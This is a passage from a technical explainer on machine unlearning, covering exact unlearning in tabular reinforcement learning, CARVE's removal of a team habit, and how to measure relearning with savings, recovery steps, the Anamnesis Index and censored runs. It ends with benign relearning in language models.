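Retraining after every request would make deletion exact, but it would take a lot of computation. Total-variation stability makes most of that retraining unnecessary. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. An algorithm is ρ-TV-stable if swapping one user for another changes its output distribution by at most ρ in this distance. With ρ = 0.01, the swap can't change any outcome's probability by more than one percentage point. Stability alone doesn't delete anything, but it means that the existing agent is usually an equally valid result of training without the user, so the developer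 can keep it. The value of ρ affects how often the developer has to retrain, but not whether the deletion is exact.

The construction starts from UCB-VI, an algorithm that counts how often each action has led from one state to another and records the reward that followed. It computes a policy from this data, adding a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions so that the agent explores them. The stable version adds random noise to the counts to hide any one user's contribution and enlarges the bonus to allow for the noise.

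The algorithm keeps the counts in a binary tree. Each leaf holds the counts from one episode, and each node above holds the total of the two nodes below it. Every node, including each leaf, has its own noise. To get the counts after seven episodes, the algorithm adds the node for episodes 1 to 4, the node for 5 and 6, and the leaf for 7, so the sum contains only three noise terms.

To delete a user, the algorithm moves up the tree from that user's leaf to the top. At each node, it replaces the user's contribution to the true total with the dummy's, then draws a random number to decide whether to keep the old noisy total. It is more likely to keep the old noisy total if that total is about as plausible under the new true total as under the old one. If it keeps the noisy total at every node, the agent doesn't change. The first time it rejects one, it changes that node's noisy total and retrains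 the agent on the episodes that follow.

The probability of retraining is at most about $\rho\sqrt{2\log_2 T}$ after $T$ episodes. For a million episodes and ρ = 0.01, that is 6.3%. The price is slower learning, which the theory measures as *regret*, the total return an agent loses over all its episodes compared with perfect play. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

$$H^2\sqrt{SAT}+H^3S^2A+\frac{H^{2.5}S^2A}{\rho}$$

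with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ moves in an episode. UCB-VI already incurs the cost $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$. The term divided by ρ is the cost of stability, so a developer who halves ρ to make retraining rarer also doubles that term. Some such cost is unavoidable, because the paper also proves that every ρ-TV-stable algorithm can face regret of order $H\sqrt{SAT}+HSA/\rho$.

In grid 1, with a million episodes of 12 moves each and ρ = 0.01, the noise formula gives a standard deviation of about 1,900 visits at every node. The agent would need a great deal of experience before its counts stood out from the noise. The tree would also hold about 25,000 numbers for each episode, though the map has only 22 open squares.

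*Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* covers only tabular problems, where the agent can list every state and count its visits. A deep network has no such counts from which to subtract a user's data. The paper leaves large or continuous state spaces as an open problem. It suggests, without proof, that summaries of features might replace counts in linear models.

Even in a tabular problem, retraining needs more than stored logs, because the algorithm has to rerun later episodes with new policies. A shop's records, for example, don't show how past customers would have responded to different recommendations. The theory avoids this difficulty by treating each user as a set of responses to every possible sequence of actions, which a simulator can supply but a real customer usually can't.

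Exact unlearning provably gives the agent the same distribution as one trained with the dummy user, so on average both must take equally long to learn the deleted user's preferences. That time could still be short if many other users have similar tastes.

### A habit shared by a team

Deleting recordings of a skill doesn't necessarily remove the skill, because the agent may have learned the same behaviour from other experience. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cooperation Must Change*, try to remove a habit directly from a team of agents. In one task, Passage, simulated robots have to get through a narrow gap, and the trained team has learned to have one robot wait near the gap while another goes first. Their method, CARVE, edits the robots' policy networks to suppress this habit, regardless of which robot waits and which goes first.

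The developer first describes the habit in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. For a team at a door, the description could be

$$\varphi_f=\Diamond\big[\exists\, i\neq j:\mathrm{Block}(i,\mathrm{door})\wedge\Diamond_{\leq k}\,\mathrm{Pass}(j,\mathrm{door})\big].$$

The symbol ◇ means "eventually", so the formula means that at some point an agent $i$ blocks the door, and within $k$ steps a different agent $j$ passes through. A small program called a monitor follows each episode and records how much of the pattern the team has completed.

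CARVE then estimates how much each agent's action at each moment contributes to the habit. It replaces some agents' actions with plausible alternatives and predicts how likely the team is to complete the habit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this probability is 0.9 with both robots' real actions, 0.3 with only one robot's, and 0.1 with neither. Keeping a robot's real action raises the probability by 0.2 if the other robot's action is replaced, and by 0.6 if it is real. The average, 0.4, is that robot's score, known as a Shapley value. A separate score measures the extra risk that the two actions create together, here 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

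These scores guide the choice of which weights to change. CARVE looks for directions of change, $u$, that affect the habit strongly and other behaviour weakly, by solving

$$G_f u=\lambda(F_r+\lambda_0 I)u .$$

Here $G_f$ measures how sensitive the habit is to each change, $F_r$ does the same for behaviour the team should keep, and the small constant $\lambda_0$ stabilises the calculation. A large λ marks a promising direction. By default CARVE keeps the best eight directions and limits the changes to 12% of the policy's weights.

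Blocking the old habit could leave the robots stuck, so CARVE also trains them towards alternatives. It builds a "teacher" that gives each joint action $\mathbf{a}$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(\mathbf{a})\exp\big(\beta Q^J(\mathbf{a})-\lambda Q^{\varphi}(\mathbf{a})\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the old policy, $Q^J$ the expected return and $Q^{\varphi}$ the probability of completing the habit. (This λ is a fixed weight, separate from the one in the previous equation.) With the default weight of 8, if two joint actions are equally good and equally common but carry risks of 0.5 and 0.1, the teacher makes the safer one about 25 times as likely. The robots learn to imitate the teacher where the habit is at stake and their old policy elsewhere.

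Finally, CARVE tests the edited team with unfamiliar partners, starting positions and layouts, and with roles swapped. If the habit still appears too often, CARVE adds the episodes where it occurs to the training data and continues. The acceptance rule in the published algorithm requires adequate performance and a minimum fall in the habit's frequency, but the frequency doesn't have to approach zero.

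### What happened at the passage

Wu and colleagues compared CARVE with a *runtime shield*, a program that intercepts any action that would complete the habit but leaves the networks unchanged. They measured the habit by its worst-case elicitation rate, which is the habit's highest frequency under any of the conditions meant to provoke it.

| Team in Passage | Worst-case elicitation rate | Return |
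|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.755 | 47.5 |
| With runtime shield | 0.341 | 29.6 |
| After CARVE | 0.340 | 158.2 |

The shield only suppresses the habit. The networks still propose the forbidden actions, the robots get held up near the gap, and switching the shield off restores the team's old behavior with no further training. CARVE changes the networks themselves, so there is no shield to switch off, but the team still completed the habit in about a third of episodes under the worst condition.

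The higher return needs careful interpretation, because forgetting a habit shouldn't by itself triple a team's reward. The original team was evidently far from its best, and other methods that trained it further also raised the return, to between 103.1 and 143.5 in four cases. Results in this task also vary a lot. When Wu and colleagues compared the edited robots with their own teacher, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in return ran from −8 to 231.

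Across five kinds of task, CARVE reduced the average worst-case rate by 83.3%. In three of them the habit disappeared from every test, but the return sometimes dropped sharply. In a cooking game where one player had always cooked while the other delivered, it fell from 216 to 109. The shield and most other methods also eliminated that habit, but only because their teams delivered no food, which gave them a return of zero. TrajDeleter, which Wu and colleagues included for comparison, kept a return of 207 but left the habit in every episode. It was built for fixed datasets and a different purpose, so this result reflects that mismatch more than the quality of the method.

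Stronger tests on three robot tasks included swapping the robots' identities before the networks chose their actions and using unfamiliar starting conditions. In Passage, the edited team's habit rate was 0.351 with swapped identities and 0.343 in unfamiliar conditions, almost the same as in the earlier test. In a flocking task, where one robot had dominated the group, the rates were 0.290 and 0.280, up from 0.222 but far below the original 0.797.

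Wu and colleagues state that they made no parameter updates during either test, so the tests measure how well the edited networks resist provocation, not how quickly they would relearn. They acknowledge that further training could bring the habit back if the original reward still makes it the best strategy. To measure relearning speed, a researcher would resume training with the original reward and count the environment steps until the habit was as frequent as before the unlearning. As with TrajDeleter, the return would be a poor measure of relearning, because in Passage it was already higher after the unlearning than before.

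### The methods side by side

None of the researchers behind these methods counted the steps that an agent needs to relearn its target.

| Method | Target | Access needed | How success was judged | Relearning measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decremental reinforcement learning | An environment, or one trajectory within it | The target environment or stored samples from it, and states from elsewhere | Lower reward; for whole environments also more moves and a less accurate reconstruction of the map | No |
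| Environment poisoning | An environment, or one trajectory within it | A copy of the target that the developer can alter, and states from elsewhere | As for the decremental method | No |
| TrajDeleter | Recorded trajectories | The full dataset and both of the agent's networks, but no environment | Audit against shadow agents, and return | No; agents learned the data again, but only for a fixed period and with returns as the only result |
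| Exact unlearning | One user's episode | Noisy counts kept from the start of training, and later users' responses if retraining is needed | Mathematical proof | No; the proof implies the same average as for an agent trained without the user |
| Runtime shield | A team habit | Control over the agents' actions while they run | Frequency of the habit, and return | No; switching it off restores the habit without training |
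| CARVE | A team habit | The policy networks, a simulator and a formula for the habit | Frequency of the habit, including under provocation, and return | No |

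## Running a relearning test

Nobody seems to have counted the environment steps a reinforcement-learning agent needs to relearn something that researchers deliberately made it forget. Ye and colleagues and *Data Duplication* adopt the performance standard, which accepts a lower score as sufficient evidence of forgetting. The test described here therefore borrows from transfer learning and from unlearning in image classifiers, where researchers have used similar measures for years.

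### The procedure

The experimenter has to make most of the decisions before the first run. The test could go as follows, with grid 1 from the earlier example as the target and invented settings.

1. Save the unlearned agent's weights and leave that file alone. Every run starts from a copy.
2. Write down the recovery threshold (a return of 1, say, which allows ten moves), the budget (200,000 environment steps), the learning algorithm and its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate.
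3. Before any training, measure the agent's return in grid 1 and in the nineteen retained grids.
4. Train a copy in grid 1 with the original rewards.
5. After every 1,000 environment steps, pause the training and let the agent play without learning and without random moves. Record the return.
6. After every 10,000 environment steps, do the same in the retained grids.
7. Continue to the end of the budget, even if the return recovers early.
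8. Repeat the training with many random seeds, and put the comparison agents through the same test.

Xu and colleagues require developers to declare thresholds and rules for handling uncertainty before they judge whether unlearning has worked. To support a claim of success, tests must show that the target's remaining influence is low enough, retained performance is high enough and other changes are small enough. If any of these tests is missing, the claim is unsupported. Without such rules, a tester could make almost any agent appear to have unlearned the target by trying ten learning rates and reporting only the slowest recovery. To test against an attacker, who would pick the best settings available, the tester can fix a list of learning rates in advance and report the fastest recovery.

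Each copy should start with an empty store of experience, because an agent that still had its old moves from grid 1 could relearn the grid from them in hardly any new steps. Every agent also needs the same number of gradient updates per environment step, since an agent that updates its network four times after each step can learn more from each step than one that updates only after every fourth. The tester should also give every agent the same exploration settings and optimizer starting state, as both can change the number of steps needed to relearn.

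Steps taken during an evaluation don't count towards the total, because the agent learns nothing from them. One evaluation episode is enough in grid 1, as the same policy always takes the same route. Where chance affects the outcome, the tester should average over perhaps 20 episodes. The interval between evaluations limits the precision of the result. If the tester evaluates every 1,000 steps and first sees a recovery at 2,000, the recovery could have happened at any point between 1,000 and 2,000. The intervals should be shorter at the beginning if the agent relearns quickly.

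The first check of the retained grids reveals any over-unlearning, and the later checks help explain how the agent regained its score. An agent that trains only in grid 1 might memorise a single route and get worse in the other nineteen grids instead of recovering its old skill. A tester can prevent this by mixing in practice in the retained grids, but should then report the steps in grid 1 separately from the total.

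A random seed is the number from which a program generates its chance events, such as exploratory moves. Repeating relearning from one unlearned agent with different seeds shows how much chance affects relearning, but not how much it affects unlearning. These runs are not independent tests of the unlearning method, however many there are. To judge the method, researchers have to train several agents, make each forget, and then let each relearn.

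### Recovery steps and savings

Suppose the evaluations take place after $n_1<n_2<\ldots$ environment steps, starting with $n_1=0$, and the agent's return at each is $R(n_i)$. With a recovery threshold $R^*$, the agent's recovery steps are

$$N=\min\{\,n_j : R(n_i)\ge R^* \text{ for } i=j,\ldots,j+w-1\,\}.$$

An agent's recovery steps are the step count at the first of $w$ consecutive evaluations with returns at or above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the evaluations from 1,000 to 6,000 steps give returns of −200, 3, −200, 1, 3 and 3, where −200 means that the agent was stuck until it reached the limit of 200 moves. With $w=1$, the agent would count as recovered at 2,000 steps, although it failed the next evaluation. With $w=3$, its recovery steps are 4,000. If an agent first reaches the threshold just before the budget runs out, the tester needs to run a few more evaluations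 to confirm the recovery.

The savings are

$$S=1-\frac{N_u}{N_f},$$

where $N_u$ is the median number of recovery steps for the unlearned agents and $N_f$ the median for fresh agents. This is Ebbinghaus's formula applied to agents. Savings are negative if the unlearned agent takes longer than a fresh one, as it might after environment poisoning has filled it with false beliefs. A fresh agent is not the only possible comparison, and other comparisons can lead to different conclusions.

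If $N$ is 0, unlearning did not bring the return below the threshold. The tester then has to measure the target by something other than the return, such as how often a team falls back into a habit.

### Time to threshold and jumpstart

Recovery steps correspond to a measure used in transfer learning, the use of experience from one task to learn another faster. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, call this measure *time to threshold*, the learning time an agent needs to reach a performance level that the researcher sets in advance. They treat learning time as a stand-in for the amount of data, because a reinforcement-learning agent gets data only by interacting with its environment. A relearning test applies the measure to an unusual case of transfer, in which the old and new tasks are the same.

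Taylor and Stone distinguish two ways of counting training time. Researchers can add up the time spent on both tasks, or count only the time spent on the new one. Relearning tests use the second approach and leave out both the original training and the unlearning.

Another of Taylor and Stone's measures, *jumpstart*, is the improvement in an agent's initial performance that comes from earlier experience. The low scores that Ye and colleagues report after unlearning show that most of the jumpstart is gone. Taylor and Stone object that jumpstart measures only performance before learning begins. The same objection applies to unlearning research that reports the score after unlearning but doesn't measure how quickly the agent relearns.

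Taylor and Stone list three more measures: final performance, total reward during training, and the *transfer ratio*, which compares the areas under two learning curves:

$$r=\frac{\text{area with transfer}-\text{area without transfer}}{\text{area without transfer}}.$$

Taylor and Stone point out that adding one point to every episode's return changes the ratio, even though the agents learn exactly as before. Negative returns, which are common in gridworlds, cause a worse problem. If the area is −1,000 for a fresh agent and −500 for an unlearned agent, the unlearned agent did better, but the ratio is −0.5, which wrongly indicates a loss. Recovery steps don't have this flaw, because adding a point to every return and to the threshold leaves the count unchanged. They have other weaknesses, and Taylor and Stone recommend using several measures together.

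### Relearn time and the Anamnesis Index

Researchers who study unlearning in classifiers measure relearning in training time instead of environment steps. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, defines *relearn time* as the number of epochs, or passes through a dataset, that an unlearned model needs to regain the original model's accuracy on the forgotten data. According to *CovarNav* (2023), which proposes an unlearning method, relearning speed better indicates how much information remains than accuracy does, because a developer can lower accuracy on the forgotten data simply by adjusting the classifier's weights.

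Requiring exactly the original accuracy can mislead, since a model may hover just below it for many epochs. The *Anamnesis Index*, which *CovarNav* credits to Chundawat and colleagues, therefore allows a margin α. If $r_\alpha(M)$ is the time a model $M$ needs to get within that margin of the original accuracy, the index is

$$\mathrm{AIN}=\frac{r_\alpha(M_u)}{r_\alpha(M_s)},$$

where $M_u$ is the unlearned model and $M_s$ is a model trained from scratch on the retained data alone. The ideal value is 1. A value far below 1 suggests that the unlearned model still has some of the information. *CovarNav* warns that a value far above 1 may also be a bad sign, because unlearning may have changed the weights so heavily that the change itself is noticeable.

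In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of $M_s$ is a never-exposed agent, while savings compare the unlearned agent with a fresh one. In the earlier example, the fresh agent needed 20,000 steps and the unlearned agent needed 5,000, so the savings were 0.75. If a never-exposed agent needs 6,000 steps, the index is 5,000/6,000, or about 0.83, which is close to the ideal.

The margin also needs a clear definition. *CovarNav* describes α as the percentage of the original accuracy that the model has to reach, and sets it to 0.1. Taken literally, this means a model that used to score 93% would have recovered at 0.093%, so α must be a margin below the original accuracy, as *Machine Unlearning* describes it. Even then, 0.1 could mean 0.1% or 10%, which would put the threshold at 92.9% or 83.7%. A tester can avoid this confusion by publishing the threshold itself.

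Some studies measure relearning in seconds. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) argues that seconds give little insight into how a model learns, and proposes a measure based on how its training converges. Seconds also depend on the hardware and on whatever else is running on it. Environment steps don't, but they leave out the amount of computation, so gradient updates are worth recording as well.

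### Accuracy after a fixed amount of relearning

A researcher can also fix the amount of training and record how much performance a model regains. Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026) do this for classifiers in *Learning with Unlearning*. Their method, LwU, resets the network weights that matter mainly for the data to be deleted rather than the data to be kept. To test for remaining knowledge, they train a copy of the network on the deleted data for five epochs and compare its accuracy with that of a network retrained without the data.

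The detailed tables give the accuracy after the first and fifth epochs. In one experiment, a small network unlearns one of the ten classes of photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. SCRUB, UNSIR and Amnesiac are earlier unlearning methods.

| Network | Accuracy on the deleted class before relearning | After 1 epoch | After 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 0% | 57.7% |
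| Original | 93.5% | 50.9% | 95.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0% | 30.3% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 0.5% | 98.1% |
| LwU | 0% | 0.8% | 94.3% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 100% | 100% |

After one epoch, LwU is within a point of the retrained network. After five, LwU is 36.6 points ahead of the retrained network, and SCRUB is 27.4 points behind the retrained network. Two measurements are not enough to calculate an Anamnesis Index. LwU and the retrained network both pass 50% between the first and fifth epochs, and the table doesn't show which did so sooner.

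The gap was wider in a larger network, ResNet-18, where accuracy after five epochs was 94.0% for LwU and 0.1% for the retrained network. Vahedifar and colleagues also tried an attack that guesses whether particular images were in the training data. In the same setting, it scored 53.4 against LwU, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The relearning test therefore showed a clear difference that the attack almost failed to detect. Memory may not explain all of that difference. A network that has only seen nine classes has probably learned never to give the tenth as an answer, and it has to overcome that before its accuracy can rise.

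Oddly, the original network's accuracy on the class fell from 93.5% to 50.9% after an epoch of training on that class, so the relearning procedure itself must do some damage at first. In other experiments, Vahedifar and colleagues mixed in an equal number of retained images and froze the averages that the network uses to scale its internal signals. With these changes, LwU reached 91.7% after one epoch in separate runs with the same kind of network, compared with 0.8% in the table. The details of the training can evidently make the difference between almost no recovery and almost complete recovery. Testers of reinforcement-learning agents can check for this problem by running the relearning test on the original agent. If its return drops at first, the test itself is disrupting the agents.

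Amnesiac's perfect score probably has a different cause: after an epoch of training on one class, the network gave that class as its answer to every image. Before relearning, its accuracy across all ten classes was 10%, no better than guessing. Accuracy on the deleted class alone doesn't show whether the network has really recovered, which is another reason to test the retained tasks during relearning.

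When Vahedifar and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, the retrained network still scored 0% after five epochs. Each CIFAR-100 class has about a tenth as many images as a CIFAR-10 class, so five epochs amount to far less training. The test ended before the retrained network had begun to recover, so it couldn't show how long recovery would take.

### Runs that never recover

Budgets cause the same problem in reinforcement learning. Suppose a tester retrains an agent on grid 1 with five seeds and a budget of 200,000 environment steps. Three runs recover, at 40,000, 60,000 and 90,000 steps, and two do not recover within the budget. Every fresh agent takes 120,000 steps. In this invented example, the result depends heavily on which average the tester uses.

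| Summary | Recovery steps | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three runs that recovered | 63,000 | 0.47 |
| Median of all five runs | 90,000 | 0.25 |
| Mean of all five, with unfinished runs set at the budget | 118,000 | 0.02 |

The mean over the runs that recovered is misleading because it leaves out the runs in which relearning was hardest. It also gets smaller as the budget shrinks, so a tester could make the agent appear to relearn faster by stopping the experiment sooner. With a budget of 70,000 steps, only two runs would recover, and their mean would be 50,000.

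Counting each unfinished run as 200,000 steps, the full budget, keeps it in the mean but understates its length. The true mean is therefore above 118,000 by an unknown amount. The calculated mean also depends on the budget. If the tester doubled the budget and the two runs still failed, the mean would rise to 198,000.

The median is the best single figure here because it doesn't depend on how long the two unfinished runs would have taken. Three of the five runs recovered, so the median is 90,000 steps, and any budget above 90,000 would give the same answer. If only two had recovered, the tester would know just that the median was above 200,000 and the savings were below −0.67. If the unlearned agents' median were 90,000 but most of the fresh agents failed to finish, the savings would be above 0.55. Publishing a limit like this is better than inventing an exact value.

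Statisticians call an unfinished run *censored* because only a lower limit on its duration is known. The same problem arises in medical studies when some patients are still alive at the end, and the methods used there also work here. The simplest is to plot the share of runs that have recovered by each step, which here is 20% at 40,000 steps, 40% at 60,000, and 60% from 90,000 up to the budget.

The plot needs a correction if a run stops early for an unrelated reason. Suppose the run that recovered at 60,000 steps had crashed at 50,000 instead. One run in five recovers at 40,000, which leaves 80% unrecovered. At 90,000, one of the three remaining runs recovers, which leaves two thirds of that 80%, or 53%, so the estimated share of recoveries is 47%. Counting the crashed run as a failure would give 40%, and dropping it would give 50%. This calculation is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, and it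 assumes that crashes are unrelated to how well the agent is relearning.

Five seeds also leave a lot of uncertainty about the median. The chance that all five runs fall on the same side of the true median is one in sixteen, so the range from the fastest run to the slowest contains the true median about 94% of the time. In the example, that range is from 40,000 steps to somewhere above 200,000. With 20 seeds, the range from the sixth-fastest run to the fifteenth-fastest contains the true median about 96% of the time and is usually much narrower.

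An average can even be a result that no run produced. For one variation of LwU, Vahedifar and colleagues report a mean accuracy after relearning of 62.7%, with a standard deviation of 54.4 points over three seeds. Because accuracy must lie between 0% and 100%, one seed must have stayed close to zero while the other two averaged about 94%. Listing the three values would have made this obvious.

Like low savings, a run that never recovers doesn't prove forgetting, because the agent may be stuck in behaviour that keeps it away from the goal.

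### Choosing the threshold

Taylor and Stone criticise time to threshold because the threshold can be arbitrary and the apparent benefit depends on it. If the threshold is too low, an agent can reach it with general skills it never lost. If it equals the best possible return, one wasted move counts as failure, and many runs may never reach it.

A fixed percentage of the original return seems a natural choice, but it fails when returns are negative. Suppose an agent's average return in the target is −44 before unlearning and −273.5 afterwards. Ninety percent of −44 is −39.6, which is better than the original agent's average. It makes more sense to measure the distance between a low reference return and the original:

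$$R^*=R_{\text{low}}+p\,(R_{\text{orig}}-R_{\text{low}}).$$

With $p=0.9$ and the unlearned agent's −273.5 as the low reference, the threshold is about −67. This works for a single agent but is unfair when comparing methods, because the method that lowers the return most gets the easiest threshold. If another method had lowered the return only to −100, its threshold would be about −50. All the agents should therefore have the same threshold, perhaps with a randomly moving agent's return as the low reference.

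The threshold can even change which agent appears to have forgotten more. Suppose agent A reaches a return of −9 in grid 1 after 10,000 steps and a return of 3 after 80,000, while agent B needs 30,000 and 50,000 steps. Agent B appears to have forgotten more if the threshold is −9, but agent A does if it is 3. Neither result is wrong, because agent A relearns how to reach the goal sooner but takes longer to perfect its route.

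### Publishing the whole curve

Taylor and Stone note that researchers can compare agents over a range of thresholds, although this produces a curve of time against threshold instead of a single number. If testers also publish the return at every evaluation for every seed, readers can check whether a conclusion holds at other thresholds without rerunning the experiment.

The full curves also distinguish agents with the same recovery steps. One agent might regain most of its return in the first 2,000 steps and need another 88,000 for the last few points. Another might show no improvement for 85,000 steps and then recover quickly. Both have recovery steps of about 90,000, but an owner who wants a dangerous skill to stay forgotten should worry more about the first, which was nearly as capable as before after 2,000 steps. In a more extreme case, an agent quickly regains 85% of its lost return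 and then stops improving, so with a threshold of 90% it counts as never having recovered.

The published data should include the curves for the retained tasks, the unfinished runs up to the point where they stopped, and the evaluation before any relearning, which gives the jumpstart. They should also include each agent's relearning curve, because the average can rise smoothly, as if every agent had relearned gradually, even when each agent recovered suddenly at a different time.

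## Choosing the agent to compare with

Suppose an unlearned agent needs 60,000 environment steps to reach the recovery threshold. This number alone doesn't show whether unlearning worked, because an agent that never learned the target might also need 60,000 steps, or it might need a million. The tester has to run the same test on at least one other agent. The candidates are the original agent before unlearning, a fresh agent with random weights, and a never-exposed agent that trained on all the retained tasks but not on the target.

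### What each comparison costs

The developer already has the original agent, so it doesn't need to be trained for the comparison. It starts above the threshold, so it needs zero steps to recover. The threshold is based on its return, and its results show how an agent with all its knowledge behaves under the test. Comparing with the original agent can't show why an unlearned agent relearns quickly.

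Comparing the unlearned agent with a fresh one shows how many training steps someone who wants the target skill would save by starting with the unlearned agent instead of from scratch. The savings come from any remaining memory of the target, but also from everything useful that the agent learned elsewhere, such as how to go around a wall. Training a fresh agent takes fairly little compute, since it learns only the target and needs no training beyond the relearning test.

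A never-exposed agent has the general skill but no memory of the target, so comparing with it separates the two. It is also by far the slowest comparison to prepare. Ye and colleagues took 746 seconds to retrain an agent without ten of its hundred gridworlds, compared with 65 seconds to unlearn the ten with their decremental method. The gap can be much larger for other methods. Wu and colleagues report that removing a team's habit with CARVE was 102 to 585 times faster than the original training, so repeating that training to produce a reference team would take more than a hundred times as long as the unlearning. The tester also needs several never-exposed agents, because a single agent's result may be due to chance.

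Developers use unlearning to avoid retraining, and a developer who had already trained a never-exposed agent could often just deploy it. Comparing with such an agent is therefore mainly useful in research on small agents. For a large agent, a substitute that takes less compute might be to train the *original* agent in new environments that resemble the target and count the steps it needs to master them. Because the agent has never seen these environments, this count gives a rough estimate of how many steps a never-exposed agent would need in the target. The estimate is less accurate if the environments differ much from the target.

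### The retrained agent that hardly got worse

An agent that was never exposed to the target can still perform well there. Ye and colleagues retrained an agent without the target, and it performed there almost as well as the original. They explain that it had learned general rules elsewhere, such as avoiding obstacles and reaching the goal as quickly as possible, which also worked in the target.

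This agent wasn't given a relearning test, but it would probably have passed most thresholds at the first evaluation. Its recovery steps would then be zero or close to it, and its savings relative to a fresh agent would be nearly 100%, even though it had never entered the environment. A tester who compared it only with a fresh agent would conclude that it remembered the target almost perfectly.

General rules help more with some tasks than with others. An agent can use them to get round a wall it can see, but not to work out one person's taste in films. Ye and colleagues didn't report how well a film recommender retrained without the user would have done. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the unlearned recommender's accuracy of about two thirds for that user came only from knowing which films are popular, or also from information it had retained about the user.

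### An agent that fails in only one place

Ye and colleagues say their methods erase only the features specific to the target and preserve the general rules. They use this to explain why unlearned agents still did well in five unfamiliar gridworlds. But an agent that had lost only those features would also do well in the target, because it would treat it as another unfamiliar grid. If an agent does well in unfamiliar grids but fails in the target, it has learned to fail there.

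This failure may reveal the target. Someone with a copy of the agent and a set of candidate maps could run the agent on each and look for the one where it does unusually badly. In the gridworld, the average number of moves nearly tripled in the target and hardly changed elsewhere, so the target would probably stand out. Ye and colleagues argue that randomness in the agent's choices hides the layout. That applies to an observer trying to draw the map, but it doesn't help against someone who already has the map and wants to know whether its owner asked for it to be forgotten.

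Ye and colleagues reply to the retraining standard that the meaning of forgetting depends on the application, and that the aim in theirs is poor performance. They treat accurate recommendations for a user who has withdrawn as a privacy risk, because accuracy indicates that the agent understands that user's habits. That is reasonable if the accuracy comes from the user's data. It is less convincing when the agent can navigate a house it never trained in, since it can't leak information it never received. They themselves give a stricter aim for privacy applications in general, which is a model with no exposure to the data.

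Because ordinary retraining fails their definition, they also compare their methods with the agent retrained with a reversed loss on the target's samples. That agent is a poor reference for a relearning test because it trained on the target's data and learned to fail. If an unlearned agent recovered as slowly as this one, the tester would know that both are hard to repair, but not whether either had lost its knowledge.

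The choice of reference also affects a measure that Ye and colleagues call *forget quality*. They start with the "truth ratio", which compares how likely the agent is to choose wrong and right moves along a route through the target:

$$\text{truth ratio}=\frac{\sum_{s} w(s)}{\sum_{s} c(s)} .$$

Here $c(s)$ is the probability that the agent makes the right move in state $s$, and $w(s)$ is the average probability of the wrong moves there. Both sums run over the states on the route. An agent that always moves correctly has a ratio of 0, and one that moves at random has a ratio of 1. A statistical test compares the unlearned agent's ratios with those of a "retained" agent. A high p-value, meaning the test found no clear difference, counts as strong forgetting.

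Ye and colleagues expect a well-unlearned agent to have a high ratio, "resembling an agent that has never seen" the target. Yet the agent they retrained without the target played well there, so its ratio should be low. They don't make clear which retrained agent they compared the unlearned one with. If it was the ordinary one, a high p-value would suggest that the unlearned agent still plays well, but if it was the one with the reversed loss, the same p-value would suggest that both agents play badly.

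### One result, two conclusions

In an invented example, a fresh agent needs 400,000 environment steps to master the target, a never-exposed agent needs 40,000, and the unlearned agent needs 60,000. Compared with the fresh agent, the unlearned agent has savings of 85% (1 − 60,000/400,000), so unlearning looks like a failure. But the unlearned agent is 20,000 steps slower than the never-exposed agent, so it has no remaining advantage from having trained on the target.

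The table applies the savings formula to three possible results for the unlearned agent, first with the fresh agent's steps in the denominator and then with the never-exposed agent's.

| Unlearned agent's recovery steps | Savings against the fresh agent | Savings against the never-exposed agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 75% |
| 40,000 | 90% | 0% |
| 60,000 | 85% | −50% |

All three results look like failures of unlearning when compared with the fresh agent, and they differ by only 12.5 percentage points, because the 360,000 steps saved by general skill almost hide the 30,000 saved by memory. Only the first result points to a surviving memory when the comparison is with the never-exposed agent.

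The never-exposed agent is not a useful comparison if it reaches the threshold without any training, as would probably happen in Ye and colleagues' gridworlds. No unlearned agent can recover in fewer than zero steps, so the test couldn't detect a remaining memory, however strong. The tester would need a stricter threshold, or a target that depends on something general skill can't supply, such as knowing which of several identical doors has a key behind it.

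Research on image classifiers shows that the choice of comparison can change which unlearning methods appear to fail. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) tried to restore a forgotten class of images without using any images. They fed random vectors to the classifier's last layer, relabelled the ones it was least sure about as the forgotten class, and retrained only that layer. Several unlearning methods left the class substantially recoverable. But a network that has never seen a class may also have features that help distinguish it from others, so they subtracted the score of a network retrained without the class. Only some of the methods left the class more recoverable than it was in this reference network.

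### When harmless training brings the target back

So far the unlearned agent has relearned by practising the target itself. Language models can also regain forgotten material by training on something else, which researchers call *benign relearning*. A model that never had the material should ideally gain none of it from such training, so comparing with a never-exposed model is especially informative in this case.

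Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, used a language model that had learned invented biographies of 200 fictitious authors. They made it forget ten of the authors, then trained it further on one of two harmless sets of questions. One set asked about the forgotten authors but never for their names. The other asked for the full names of different authors, using the same wording as the forgotten questions. The second set consistently brought back more of the forgotten names, and with one unlearning method it brought back all of them. A model retrained without the ten authors recovered none of the names at any check, the last of which came after 47 training steps. The names must therefore have come from what unlearning had left in the model, not from the harmless questions.

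Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had mainly suppressed the standard phrasing of the answers ("The full name of the author is...") and, to a lesser extent, the names. Training on the same phrasing about other authors restored the phrasing, and the names returned with it. When they paraphrased the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning, the model had to suppress the names themselves, and after 50 unlearning steps none came back.

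The effect appears with more than one dataset. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that most of the unlearned models it tested recovered target knowledge after training on 1,000 general instructions. In *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, recovery was stronger when the new text was closer in topic to the forgotten text. Yoon and colleagues dispute that explanation because the sets of text differed in size, so the models received different amounts of training. With equal training, related text lost most of its advantage, and in a test on Harry Potter trivia, even meaningless Latin filler worked about as well as related text.

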